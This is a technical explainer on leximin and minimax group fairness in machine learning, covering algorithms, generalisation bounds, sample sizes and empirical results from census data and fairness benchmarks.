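The auditor only has to sort the groups by risk, even when there are too many sets to check one by one. Among all sets of r groups, the r groups with the highest risks always have the largest total. Suppose the risks are 0.42 for group A, 0.10 for group B and 0.35 for group C, and the limits are 0.40 for one group, 0.70 for two and 0.90 for three.

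| Groups with the highest risks | Total risk | Limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A and C | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| A, B and C | 0.87 | 0.90 | none |

The auditor's best move is to put all the weight on the worst violation, the pair A and C. If no total exceeds its limit, the best move is to put no weight on anything.

The learner then faces an ordinary training problem in which groups A and C count equally and group B doesn't count at all. It follows a "no-regret" method, whose average result over many moves is nearly as good as that of the best single choice in hindsight. If it jumped straight to the best model for A and C, group B's risk might rise sharply and the next move would have to reverse that. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved that if one player uses a no-regret method while the other always makes the best reply, the averages of their moves approach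 a solution of the game. The designer keeps the learner's average model and its limit, and goes on to round j + 1.

### What Diana and colleagues prove

For regression, the learner adjusts the model's coefficients in small steps in the direction that reduces the weighted loss. Diana and colleagues prove that the final model is approximately leximin on the training data, for any tolerance α, if the loss is convex and bounded, with a bounded slope, and the set of allowed coefficients is convex and bounded. Averaging the coefficients gives a single model that treats identical people identically. The designer can also stop after a chosen number of levels.

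For yes-or-no classifiers with zero-one loss, they prove that a similar result holds with high probability for randomised classifiers. The learner repeatedly adds random noise to the penalty for each possible mistake and calls an ordinary training routine, to build a mixture of classifiers. The theorem assumes that the routine always finds the best classifier for the penalties it is given. For many model classes, no known algorithm can do this efficiently in the worst case, so practitioners use routines that usually work well. The guarantee then depends on how well those routines perform.

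Both algorithms are efficient in the theoretical sense that the number of steps grows only polynomially. The numbers can still be enormous. For regression, round j uses

T = 4j²(GD + L)²(2α + jL)² / α⁴

steps, where L is the largest possible loss, G the steepest slope of the loss and D the width of the set of coefficients. If L and GD are both 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, round one alone takes about 1.7 billion steps, and halving the tolerance multiplies that by almost sixteen. For classification with 10,000 people, the smallest group having 1,000, the corresponding figure is about 27 million billion.

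These figures cover the worst case, and a designer can often stop much earlier. A round is nearly solved once neither the learner nor the auditor could gain much by changing its move. The designer can check this for the auditor by sorting the groups, and for the learner with one weighted training run.

### Minimising a single exponential sum

Abernethy and colleagues study a method without rounds. Written for risks, it minimises

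Σ_g exp(c × R_g(f))

for a large number c. The exponential function grows so quickly that the highest risk dominates the sum. Among models that tie on the highest risk, the second-highest makes the most difference, and so on down the list.

A larger c gives the worst-off group more priority. When c is 1, the sums for f_1 and f_3 are 3.74 and 3.76, so f_1 ranks above f_3, as it would by average risk. When c is 10, the sums are 35.0 and 33.6, so f_3 ranks above f_1, as it does under leximin.

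Abernethy and colleagues prove that the minimiser approaches the leximin solution as c grows, provided that the set of available outcomes is stable. A set is stable if the round-by-round method can get arbitrarily close to the leximin solution when the tolerance is small enough. Every convex polytope (a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners) is stable, including the set of expected risks from mixing a finite list of classifiers.

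The outcomes in the example with h_1 and h_2 form a line segment, which is also a polytope, so the example is stable in this sense. With a tolerance of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the designer could use h_2 at most 0.5% of the time, and the third-highest error would be 0.0025. Stability guarantees that a small enough tolerance will work, but it doesn't determine how small the tolerance must be.

Abernethy and colleagues also construct sets where no amount of precision is enough. In one, a curved, convex set of outcomes for three parties, the leximin solution gives the best-off party 1, but that party can end up with 0.75 at any tolerance above zero. In another, made of two joined line segments, the exact minimiser of the exponential sum stays far from the leximin solution however large c is.

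Linear regression with squared loss avoids this problem under the conditions that make the minimax model unique. Any model that nearly attains γ_1 is then close to that unique model, so all the risks converge as the tolerance shrinks. They can still be sensitive to the tolerance; for the loan applicants, for example, group A's risk moved by eleven times the tolerance.

How quickly the exponential method gets there depends on the level. With m groups, the highest and second-highest risks are never more than about log(m)/c above their exact leximin values, even if the set is unstable. For sixty groups, c = 410 brings both within 0.01. At the third level and beyond, progress can be arbitrarily slow, even on a line segment. The classifiers h_1 and h_2 show the contrast:

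| c | Highest error | Second-highest | Third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.445 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Exact leximin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

At c = 20 the highest error is already almost right, but the method still mixes h_1 and h_2 nearly equally.

A large c also causes numerical problems. The theorems allow the sum to be slightly above its minimum, but when risks can be as high as 1, the gap must be smaller than exp(−c). For c = 100 that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. The theorems therefore help explain why the method should work, but they are less useful for certifying the result of a particular run.

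### Solvers that are only approximately right

Some leximin algorithms fail when a solver is slightly inaccurate. A popular one raises everyone's benefit together until some party can't gain more without pushing another below the common level. It then fixes that party's benefit and continues with the rest. In an example from Hartman and colleagues, two people divide one unit and should get 0.5 each. If the solver returns 0.49 as the common level, either person could still rise to 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm fixes nobody's benefit and may never stop.

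The version with sums always stops. Hartman and colleagues prove that if the solver comes within ε of the best value in every round, the final answer is leximin to within the same ε, however many parties there are. If the solver instead guarantees only a fraction of the best value, some accuracy is lost, so a solver that guarantees 90% of the best value gives an 89% approximation to leximin.

This doesn't contradict the instability results, because Hartman and colleagues define "approximately leximin" differently. They generalise a definition that Monika Henzinger and colleagues proposed in 2022, partly to make solutions robust to noise. The definition rules out an outcome only if another does at least as well at every lower level and substantially better at the next.

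Abernethy and colleagues compare the two meanings on three outcomes, with benefits of (10, 1, 1), (9.99, 0.99, 0.99) and (5, 5, 0.99), using a tolerance of 0.01. The exact leximin outcome is (10, 1, 1). Abernethy and colleagues also accept (9.99, 0.99, 0.99), because every level is within 0.01 of its exact value. Hartman and colleagues reject that outcome, because (5, 5, 0.99) has the same lowest benefit and raises the second-lowest to 5. They accept (5, 5, 0.99), though its highest benefit is half that of the exact solution.

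A designer who wants to publish the risk at each level needs the closeness that Abernethy and colleagues require, but may not be able to get it. Hartman and colleagues' standard is easier to meet and still useful, because it rules out missing a large gain at one level that was possible without any loss at the levels below.

Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) show in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that leximin can be computed without a solver for each round, using only one that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's benefits for any non-negative weights. Their algorithm calls this solver repeatedly to build a lottery, over a manageable number of outcomes, that is leximin in expected benefits. This is encouraging for machine learning, because ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of losses. With accuracy as the benefit, a designer who could train the best classifier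 for any set of group weights could compute a leximin mixture of classifiers in polynomial time.

If the solver is only approximate, the lottery keeps the same approximation factor, but under a definition that the paper describes as weaker than the one from 2023. Suppose the best achievable accuracy for the worst-off group is 80% and the factor is 90%. Any mixture that gives every group more than 72% accuracy then counts as approximately leximin, regardless of its results at the other levels. Because the factor applies to accuracy, it can also allow a large increase in error. For example, a drop from 95% accuracy to 85.5% is within the 90% factor but almost triples the error rate.

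### Computing maximin relative improvement

With two groups, maximin relative improvement is easy to compute for linear regression. Han and colleagues take the 10,001 weighted regressions that trace the Pareto frontier, calculate both groups' shares for each, and keep the model whose smaller share is largest. In the regression with slopes of 1 and 0.25, giving group A a weight of 0.2 produces the solution, θ = 0.4.

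A sweep like this becomes impractical with more groups. Even in steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 ways to divide the weight among three groups, about 4.6 million among five, and more than four trillion among ten.

For nonlinear models, Han and colleagues adjust the groups' weights during training. They start with ordinary training on everyone's data, then repeatedly multiply each group's weight by exp(−η × the group's current share), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one. The group with the smallest share gains weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have shares of 80% and 20%, one update with η = 1 changes the weights to 35% and 65%. Han and colleagues report that the results agree with the exact solutions in every configuration they considered.

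This update targets only the smallest share. Groups above the minimum keep losing weight, so they may miss improvements that could be made without making any other group worse off. Han and colleagues define the leximin version but leave computing it efficiently to future work, noting that this gets harder as the number of groups grows.

Abernethy and colleagues study a multiplicative update similar to Han and colleagues' and report an earlier finding by Syed that it can miss the leximin solution if the step size is constant. They prove that it minimises the exponential sum if the step size at step t is c/t, which makes the weights depend on the average outcome so far rather than the accumulated total. Han and colleagues' update could use the same schedule, although the proof covers mixtures of a finite list of outcomes and not neural networks.

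### Leximin for relative improvement

Existing leximin algorithms should be enough for convex losses. A group's lost share, the fraction of its available improvement that it doesn't receive, is its regret divided by Δ_g. The group's best achievable risk and Δ_g don't depend on the chosen model, so the lost share is the group's risk minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. The lost share is therefore convex whenever the risk is, and it is never negative. The group with the largest lost share has the smallest relative improvement, so applying leximin to lost shares is equivalent to applying it to relative improvements.

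This suggests the following procedure:

1. Calculate every group's risk under the baseline.
2. Train a group-optimal model for each group, and subtract its risk from the baseline risk to get Δ_g.
3. Run the rounds with sums, using lost shares in place of risks.

If the designer uses the game, the auditor sorts the groups by lost share, and the learner divides each group's weight by Δ_g before training. The only other added work is training one more model per group.

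The salary and commission example shows why the later rounds matter. Round one sets the salary coefficient to 0.4, so groups A and B each lose 36% of their full improvement. Group C's commission coefficient, w, can still be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Round two minimises the sum of the two largest lost shares, but that sum is 72% for every w in the range, so the range doesn't narrow. Round three minimises the sum of all three, 0.72 + (1 − w)², and selects w = 1, which gives group C its full improvement.

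This example isn't very sensitive to errors. If the designer overestimates the largest lost share in round one as 37%, the later rounds move the salary coefficient from 0.400 to about 0.392. Group A's share falls from 64% to 63%, group B's rises to 68%, and group C still gets everything.

The computation is harder when a group's available improvement, Δ_g, is small. If Δ_g is 0.05, computing the group's share to within one percentage point requires computing its risk to within 0.0005. Dividing by 0.05 also makes the losses and their slopes twenty times larger, which multiplies Diana and colleagues' bound on the number of steps by up to 160,000. The adjusted shares from the section on reference points limit these effects because their divisor is never less than the chosen amount δ. They are still linear rescalings of the risks, so the same algorithms apply.

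## Does the guarantee hold for people outside the training data?

The guarantees so far assume that the designer knows each group's true risk. In practice, the designer measures the average loss in a sample of people from each group, and this average differs from the true risk by chance. A model can therefore satisfy a group's guarantee in the sample but not in the population.

In the regression from the earlier sections, the slope is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, and the baseline is flat. Suppose the designer has enough data to estimate group A's slope almost exactly, but only 100 people from group B. If the noise variance is 1, the estimate of group B's slope has a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.35 would not be unusual. With that estimate, the designer would choose θ = 0.52 and report that each group receives 77% of its available improvement. Group A would in fact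 receive 77%, but group B would receive −15%.

Group B ends up worse off than under the baseline whenever the estimate of its slope is above one third.

| People sampled from group B | Standard error of its slope | Chance that group B is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.04% |

An error in the other direction hurts group A. If the designer estimates group B's slope at 0.15, the solution is θ = 0.26, and group A's share falls from 64% to 45%. More data on group A would not help, because the error is in the estimate for group B.

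### Why the smallest group sets the limit

Searching through many models makes the problem worse, because it tends to find models that did well on the sample by chance. Suppose a designer tests 1,000 classifiers on 100 people, and each classifier is really no better than a coin toss. The luckiest classifier will probably misclassify only about 34 people.

The theorems therefore need a limit on the error that holds for every model at once, called uniform convergence. Let β be the largest gap between measured and true risk, over all models in F and all groups. Han and colleagues show that a group's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of people sampled from it, so halving the gap takes four times as many people. They assume that the loss changes smoothly enough with the prediction, the model class is not too rich, and extreme losses are rare.

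For zero-one loss, two groups and 1,000 models, a standard calculation gives these limits, which hold with 95% probability:

| People in the smallest group | β |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 |

β depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, because that group's risk is the hardest to measure. The number of groups matters much less. Going from two groups to sixty raises β by only 14% if the smallest group stays the same size, though in practice the smallest group usually shrinks.

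### How much of the guaranteed share can disappear?

Let f̂ be the model that maximises the smallest measured share, and let Δ be the smallest available improvement of any group. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

smallest true share under f̂ ≥ ρ* − Cβ/Δ

for some constant C, as long as β is less than Δ/4. The proof has three steps.

1. A gain is the difference between two risks, so a measured gain is within 2β of the true gain. The same holds for a group's available improvement.
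2. Because β is below Δ/4, the measured available improvement is at least half the true one, so dividing by it can't magnify the error without limit. Han and colleagues conclude that a measured share is within 6β/Δ of the true share.
3. The designer loses up to 6β/Δ by misjudging f̂ and another 6β/Δ by misjudging the model that is really best. The proof allows a third 6β/Δ for errors in identifying each group's own optimal model.

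The total is 18β/Δ. If β is 0.001 and Δ is 0.1, the guaranteed share could fall by 18 percentage points, for example from 64% to 46%. Step 2 contains a small error. Halving the divisor should give 8β/Δ, which raises the total to 24β/Δ and the possible loss to 24 percentage points.

A more direct argument gives a smaller constant when the baseline is in the class. Suppose a model's measured share for a group is r, between 0 and 1. Correcting its gain and the available improvement by 2β each lowers the share by at most 2β(1 + r)/Δ ≤ 4β/Δ. The error in measuring the truly best model adds at most another 4β/Δ, so the total loss is at most 8β/Δ, or 0.08 in the example.

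Even this bound requires a lot of data. With 1,000 models, reducing β to 0.001 takes about 5.6 million people from each group. With 100,000 people in the smallest group, the loss could be as much as 60 percentage points when Δ is 0.1. These are worst-case figures. A specific problem can need far less data, as in the regression example, where 1,600 people from group B made harm very unlikely.

Halving Δ weakens the bound as much as cutting the smallest group to a quarter of its size. The theorem also combines the largest measurement error with the smallest available improvement, even if they belong to different groups. The proof works group by group, however, so a designer can instead compute the ratio of error to available improvement for each group and use the largest.

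Minimax regret avoids this problem because it involves no division. Mo and colleagues prove that the largest regret under their fitted model exceeds the smallest possible value by at most four times the error in estimating regret, which is how far a model's risk is above a group's best. The smallest group still limits how tight this bound is, but Δ doesn't affect it.

### How much harm is still possible?

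By Han and colleagues' theorem, no group is worse off than under the baseline if ρ* is larger than the possible loss, Cβ/Δ. If ρ* is smaller, some group may be harmed, but the harm is bounded.

The no-harm proof works just as well with measured risks. If the baseline is in the class and every group has some measured available improvement, no group's measured risk under f̂ is above its measured risk under the baseline. Let β_g be the largest measurement error for group g. Its true risk under f̂ is at most β_g above the measured one, and its true baseline risk is at most β_g below the measured one. Therefore

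R_g(f̂) ≤ R_g(f_0) + 2β_g

If β_g is 0.001, the new model makes at most two more mistakes per thousand people in the group. This limit depends only on the group's own sample, not on Δ. A large group is therefore well protected against harm even when a small group makes the guaranteed share unreliable.

The designer can't observe ρ*, but can check a group's measured gain. If that gain is more than 2β_g, the group's true gain is positive.

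### What carries over for leximin

Under the minimax rule, which minimises the largest measured risk, every group's true risk is at most γ_1 + 2β. Designers often use a second sample, called a validation set, to choose settings such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for group DRO in this case that depends on the smallest group in the validation set as well as in the training set.

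The later levels of leximin are harder to guarantee because they depend on which models survive the earlier rounds. A small β means that each model's risks are nearly the same in the sample and the population, but as the example with h_1 and h_2 showed, a tiny error in round one can change which models survive. The exact leximin risks in the sample and the population can therefore differ greatly, even when β is very small.

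Diana and colleagues solve this with their relaxed definition. They adjust each model's tolerance in each round to cancel the differences between measured and true risks, so that exactly the same models survive every round in the sample and in the population. Their theorem says that a model that is approximately leximin on the sample with tolerance α is, with high probability, approximately leximin in the population with tolerance

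α + 2ℓβ

where ℓ is the number of levels. The factor ℓ appears because their algorithms limit sums of risks. A sum of j risks can be off by jβ, and the best attainable sum can be off by the same amount, so round j needs up to 2jβ of extra tolerance. With β = 0.001, that is 0.002 in round one and 0.12 in round sixty, where it applies to the total of sixty risks.

To keep the tolerance fixed, the smallest group has to grow with the square of ℓ, so sixty levels require about 3,600 times as many people in that group as one level does. Diana and colleagues also prove a version for individual risks, where the tolerance rises by only 2β, but their algorithms don't guarantee that version. In both cases, the population guarantee is no stronger than the relaxed definition it relies on.

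### Can groups share the cost of data?

If the designer can decide how many people to sample from each group, a shared model can need much less data than separate ones. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) reviews results for a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, a measure of the class's richness. Getting within ε of the minimax risk for k groups takes about (d + k)/ε² people in total, while learning each group separately takes about dk/ε². With d = 50 and k = 60, sharing reduces the number of people needed by a factor of about 27, ignoring constants and logarithms.

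Groups can't share all the data they need, because the designer has to check that the model works for each group, and good results in one don't replace the check in another. When a single best classifier exists for all groups and the labels are only moderately noisy, one group alone needs about d/ε people. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that k groups can still need about k/ε² people under these conditions, unless the designer learns a separate classifier for each group.

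Learning is faster when every group has a model that makes no mistakes. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that a group's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n_g in this case, instead of 1/√n_g, so a hundred times as many people from the group reduces it about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. This result would not help with the loan applicants, because no model can predict their repayments perfectly.

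Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies a predictor that does nearly as well for every group as that group's best model in the class. The predictor can do this because it may lie outside the class and treat groups differently, provided that group membership can be determined from its inputs. The groups can overlap, and there can be infinitely many of them. But the error limit, ε, is weighted by group size, so a group that makes up a fraction γ of the population has a limit of ε/γ. If ε is 0.01, a group with half the population has a limit of 0.02, while a group with 1% has a limit of 1, which is no guarantee. Okoroafor proves that, under mild conditions on the classes, no method can reduce the overall data requirement by more than logarithmic factors.

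The obvious remedy is to sample more people from small groups. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) recommends this for a related problem, learning whom to treat from past records, where the smallest groups can dominate the error. If no more data are available, it suggests improving the estimates for those groups.

### Models with more parameters than data

When a large neural network fits its training data perfectly, every group appears to receive 100% of its available improvement, even if the network predicts badly for new people. The class contains networks that do exactly this, so β is too large for the theorems to be useful. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence result doesn't cover such models. The networks may still work well for new people, but showing this requires other evidence.

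A designer can recover a guarantee by holding some people's data back from training. Suppose the designer trains twenty networks, adds the baseline, and uses the held-out data to choose among these 21 models. Because the model class has only 21 members, β is small if every group has enough held-out people. The guaranteed share is then relative to the best of these 21 models for each group, not the best network that could exist.

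### When the population changes

The theorems assume that future people resemble the sample. A change in the mix of groups doesn't reduce the guaranteed share, because the earlier argument about merging groups applies to any mix. However, the share can fall if the data within a group changes. In the regression, the solution θ = 0.4 harms group B if that group's slope later drops from 0.25 to below 0.2, even if every original estimate was perfect.

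Another problem arises when a model is used on entirely new groups, for instance when a hospital adopts a model trained at other hospitals. Mo and colleagues treat the observed groups as a random sample from a larger collection and extend their regret guarantee to the whole collection. The extended guarantee includes an additional error that shrinks as the number of observed groups grows, provided that groups close to the worst case are common enough. Even millions of patients from three hospitals therefore don't make up for the lack of data from other hospitals.

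### Testing a named group for harm

To check whether a model harms older applicants, for example, a designer can test it on older applicants whose data had no role in training or choosing the model. The test compares the new model with the baseline on the same people, and it works for any kind of model.

Suppose the held-out sample has 1,000 older applicants. The new model corrects 60 of the baseline's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, a net reduction of two mistakes per hundred people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 4 fewer mistakes per hundred, so the evidence narrowly favours the new model. If it had corrected 55 and added 45, the interval would run from 3 fewer to 1 more, and the designer could rule out a large increase in mistakes but not a small one.

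Small harms take many people to detect. According to Hanashiro and colleagues, telling an error rate of η from one of η + ε takes about (ε + η)/ε² people, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 1,100 people to tell 10% from 11%, and about 100,000 to tell 10% from 10.1%. In the setting they study, testing each group separately is the best possible strategy, so groups can't reduce these numbers by pooling their data either.

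Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a designer who tests sixty groups should expect about three, even if the two models are equally good for everyone. Dividing the 5% among the sixty groups limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes each confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide. Restoring the original width takes almost three times as many people. A designer who changes the model after a failed test needs a new sample to test it again, because the old one influenced the change.

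Testing whether a group received its promised share is harder than testing for harm, because the share also depends on the group's best achievable risk. Estimates of that risk tend to be too low on the training data, because the group-optimal model was fitted to them, and too high on held-out data, because the fitted model is usually not quite the best in the class. A designer can calculate the share both ways and report the range.

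## What happens to groups in real datasets?

The choice between raw gains and shares matters only if some groups could gain much more than others. Han and colleagues checked how often this happens in the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey. They predicted the logarithm of personal income for full-time, year-round workers in each of the 50 states. They split the workers by sex, and separately into white and non-white. Each model used one feature: age, education, whether the worker was married, or whether the worker was the householder. This gave 400 configurations, each with a linear regression and a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone.

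For each configuration, they divided one group's available improvement by the other's. The ratio ran from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of configurations, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. Most of these lopsided cases came from the split by race:

| Feature | States where one sex could gain over twice as much | States where one racial group could gain over twice as much |
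|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Education | 2 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Marital status | 7 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Householder status | 3 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Han and colleagues then looked closely at six configurations from California, Hawaii and North Dakota, chosen because their ratios were far from one. The most extreme is the North Dakota case from the first section, where white workers get −74% and non-white workers 82% under minimax regret, but both get 57% under maximin relative improvement. When education is used to predict income for men and women in North Dakota, minimax regret gives women 58% and men −28%. In Hawaii, with age as the feature, neither group does worse than under the baseline, but minimax regret gives white workers 78% and non-white workers 24%.

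The imbalance shrinks when the model uses all four features together:

| State and split | Group with more to gain | Single feature | Ratio with that feature | Ratio with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, race | Non-white | Age | 10 | 3.1 |
| North Dakota, sex | Women | Education | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Hawaii, race | White | Age | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| California, race | White | Age | 2.1 | 1.1 |
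| California, sex | Men | Marital status | 1.9 | 1.2 |

A lender or employer would rarely use a single feature, so the last column better reflects practice. In that column, the groups' available improvements in California are so similar that dividing by them makes little difference, but in North Dakota it still matters.

### Is age really ten times as informative?

Han and colleagues interpret the North Dakota ratio as showing that age is about ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers. Their design doesn't establish this, because the baseline is one average for everybody, while each group's own best model has its own intercept. A group's available improvement therefore includes the gain from getting its average income right as well as the gain from using age.

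In the earlier example of one group with 90% of the workers and another with 10%, a difference in averages added 0.01 to the large group's available improvement and 0.81 to the small group's. If age has the same slope and distribution in both groups and adds 0.15 to each, the available improvements are 0.16 and 0.96, a ratio of six. Minimax regret puts the intercept halfway between the two averages, which gives the large group −56% of its available improvement and the small group 74%. Maximin relative improvement gives both groups 47%. The result is much like North Dakota's, even though age predicts income equally well in both groups here.

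Different slopes alone do not seem to explain the North Dakota figures for men and women. If education had the same distribution for both sexes and only its slope differed, a threefold ratio would leave men with about 87% of their available improvement under minimax regret, not −28%. Different average incomes are a likely reason. They would also help explain why the split by race, where one group is often much smaller, produces more extreme ratios than the split by sex, and why extra features even the ratios out.

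The groups conflict either way, because a single line can't match two different averages unless a feature distinguishes the groups. But the remedy may depend on the cause. If the cause is the difference in averages, a better measure of age won't help much, but a feature that explains why one group earns less might.

### Squared error or its root?

The models minimise squared error, but the graphs show its square root. Han and colleagues define the shares in the graphs from the same risks, and their training update for group DRO squares each group's risk first, which makes sense if the risk is a square root. The published percentages therefore probably use the root.

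Switching between mean squared error and its root has little effect on the shares when a feature explains only a small part of the variation in income. For example, if a group's own best model lowers its mean squared error from 1 to 0.9, a share of 57% measured in squared error becomes about 56% measured in its root. The switch has more effect on the ratio of the groups' available improvements, which changes by about 20% if errors are typically 20% larger in one group than in the other. It can also change which model minimises the largest regret.

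### What the census study leaves untested

Every configuration has two groups, so leximin never has a tie to break after the first step. Han and colleagues report no separate results for neural networks.

Han and colleagues also describe no held-out sample. On the data used for fitting, maximin relative improvement can't leave a group worse off than an available baseline, so its success there is mathematically guaranteed. The study doesn't show whether white workers in next year's North Dakota survey would also be better off. It also doesn't report in how many of the 400 configurations minimax regret harms a group. Six cases picked for their imbalance show that the harm can happen with real data, but not how common it is.

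### The first minimax experiments

Earlier experiments mostly compared the minimax rule with methods that equalise errors. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, using the COMPAS dataset with groups defined by race and by sex. Group errors under their minimax model ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. A method that equalised errors gave every group an error of 38–39%, which is an extreme form of levelling down because even the worst-off group did worse than under minimax.

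Those figures come from the training data, because most of the datasets with obvious fairness concerns were small. For larger datasets, Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of the data. Errors on hourly bike rentals, with the four seasons as groups, were almost the same in the training and held-out data. On internet traffic, the highest group error rose from 0.22% in the training data to 0.29% in the held-out data. The absolute change is tiny, but a different group had the highest error, so the worst-off group in the training data need not be the worst-off group in new data.

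The largest gain came in the hospital experiment by Martinez and colleagues, where accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 19.0% to 72.6%. Sampling all eight groups equally during training achieved much of that gain without a minimax method, raising the figure to 66.8%, and gave higher overall accuracy than the minimax classifier (79.4% against 76.2%). The groups were defined partly by whether the patient died. An ordinary classifier can do well on average by predicting survival for nearly everyone, but it is then wrong about most patients in a group made up entirely of those who died.

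Martinez and colleagues similarly used the seven diagnoses as the groups in HAM10000, a collection of skin images, because they found no significant disadvantage by age or race in an ordinary classifier. The worst group's squared-error score fell from 1.38 to 0.56, while the average over all patients rose from 0.31 to 0.49. On the Adult income data, the minimax rule changed very little.

According to *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for fair classification, Harvineet Singh and colleagues explained in 2023 that a flexible classifier is often minimax optimal already, so minimax training gives much the same result as ordinary training unless the groups are defined partly by the outcome. This explanation fits the early results well. Raising accuracy for patients who died mainly means accepting more false alarms among those who survived, and a hospital can do that by lowering the alarm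 threshold.

### Do fairness methods beat careful ordinary training?

Tan and colleagues ran a much harder test in NH-Fair, their 2026 benchmark of fairness without harm. It covers seven image datasets, including faces grouped by gender or race and skin images grouped by age or skin type. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, averaged the results over five runs, and used more than 10,000 hours of A100 GPU time. A method passes on a dataset if both groups do better than under a carefully tuned pooled model.

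Adding up their test results for twelve of the thirteen methods gives 83 combinations of method and dataset:

| Result compared with the tuned pooled model | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups better | 22 |
| Worse-served group better, other group worse | 9 |
| Both groups worse | 39 |
| Worse-served group worse, other group better | 13 |

The worse-served group lost in 52 of the 83 cases. Group DRO gave both groups lower scores than the pooled model on five of the seven datasets. The losses were mostly small. On those five datasets, the lowest group score was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points below the pooled model's, and differences of this size can come from chance. Even so, Group DRO did not raise the lowest score on these datasets, which is what it is designed to do.

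Exact group DRO couldn't have a higher maximum risk than the pooled model from the same class. But the networks in the benchmark had limited data and imperfect training, and Tan and colleagues scored them by accuracy or by how well they ranked patients, not by the training loss. Any of these can break the guarantee. The test is also hard to pass because an exactly optimal pooled model is Pareto optimal. A shared model can pass only if the pooled model is not exactly optimal, or if the method changes the data or the model class.

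RandAugment, the thirteenth method, did this and passed on all seven datasets. It applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images, and uses no information about groups. On the Fitz17k skin images it raised the lower-scoring group's score from 88.4 to 90.2, though on most datasets the gain was under one point. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it before specialised fairness methods. The gap between the groups' scores, the simplest measure of equality, widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more, although both groups gained.

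The benchmark also shows that a no-harm result can be unreliable when it comes from the data used to choose the model. DFR, which retrains the last layer of a network, passed on all seven datasets in the validation data but on only two in the test data. Group DRO harmed both groups on two datasets in the validation data and on five in the test data.

### Large models trained on everything

Tan and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images and are trained on far more varied data than the benchmark's datasets. They did not train these models on the benchmark's datasets. The lowest group accuracy varied greatly by task. On UTKFace, where the task is to identify gender and the groups are racial, it was about 96% or 97% for the largest models from all four families, compared with 91.8% for the tuned pooled model. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise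 wavy hair in men and women, it ranged from 32.7% to 80.5% across the four models, compared with 83.8% for the pooled model.

Increasing model size alone did little to help. Going from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised the LLaVA model's average accuracy from 68.2% to 70.8%, but its lowest group accuracy rose by less than one point and the average gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. In the Gemma family, however, the largest model had a much smaller gap than the smallest one. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. A hospital or lender that replaces a specialised model with a general one still has to compare the two group by group.

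### Harmless for which groups?

Cai and colleagues tested their method, which finds groups without demographic labels, on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing. A small neural network assigned each person to a group, and each group had its own logistic regression. They trained on three-quarters of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits.

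With two groups, overall accuracy was higher than with a pooled classifier on every dataset. It rose from 81.3% to 83.4% on Adult and from 70.7% to 74.2% on German, a credit dataset with only 1,000 people. Separate classifiers for groups defined by a recorded attribute did worse than the pooled classifier on at least four of the five datasets. On German, where the attribute was sex, accuracy fell to 65.9%. Given the first section, we would expect this when a designer splits a small dataset.

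The paper's main measure of harm applies to individuals. It counts a person as harmed if their assigned classifier is wrong and either the pooled classifier or another group's classifier is right. By this measure, 90.7% of people in the Adult test data were unharmed, and about one in eleven were harmed. A person whom every classifier gets wrong counts as unharmed, so if all the classifiers were identical, everyone would count as unharmed.

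Cai and colleagues also checked whole groups on three datasets and found none that would have preferred the pooled classifier or another group's. However, they report these results at the point where accuracy on the test data was highest, which makes them look better than results on fresh data would. The algorithm also chose the groups itself, so the check doesn't cover women or Black defendants as groups. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For the dataset on violent reoffending, the proportion unharmed with two groups is 91.7% in one table and 96.3% in another.

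### The missing test of leximin

No published experiment appears to compare leximin with plain minimax on three or more groups. Diana and colleagues introduced leximin to fair learning with definitions, algorithms and proofs. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (2022) followed with more definitions and algorithms.

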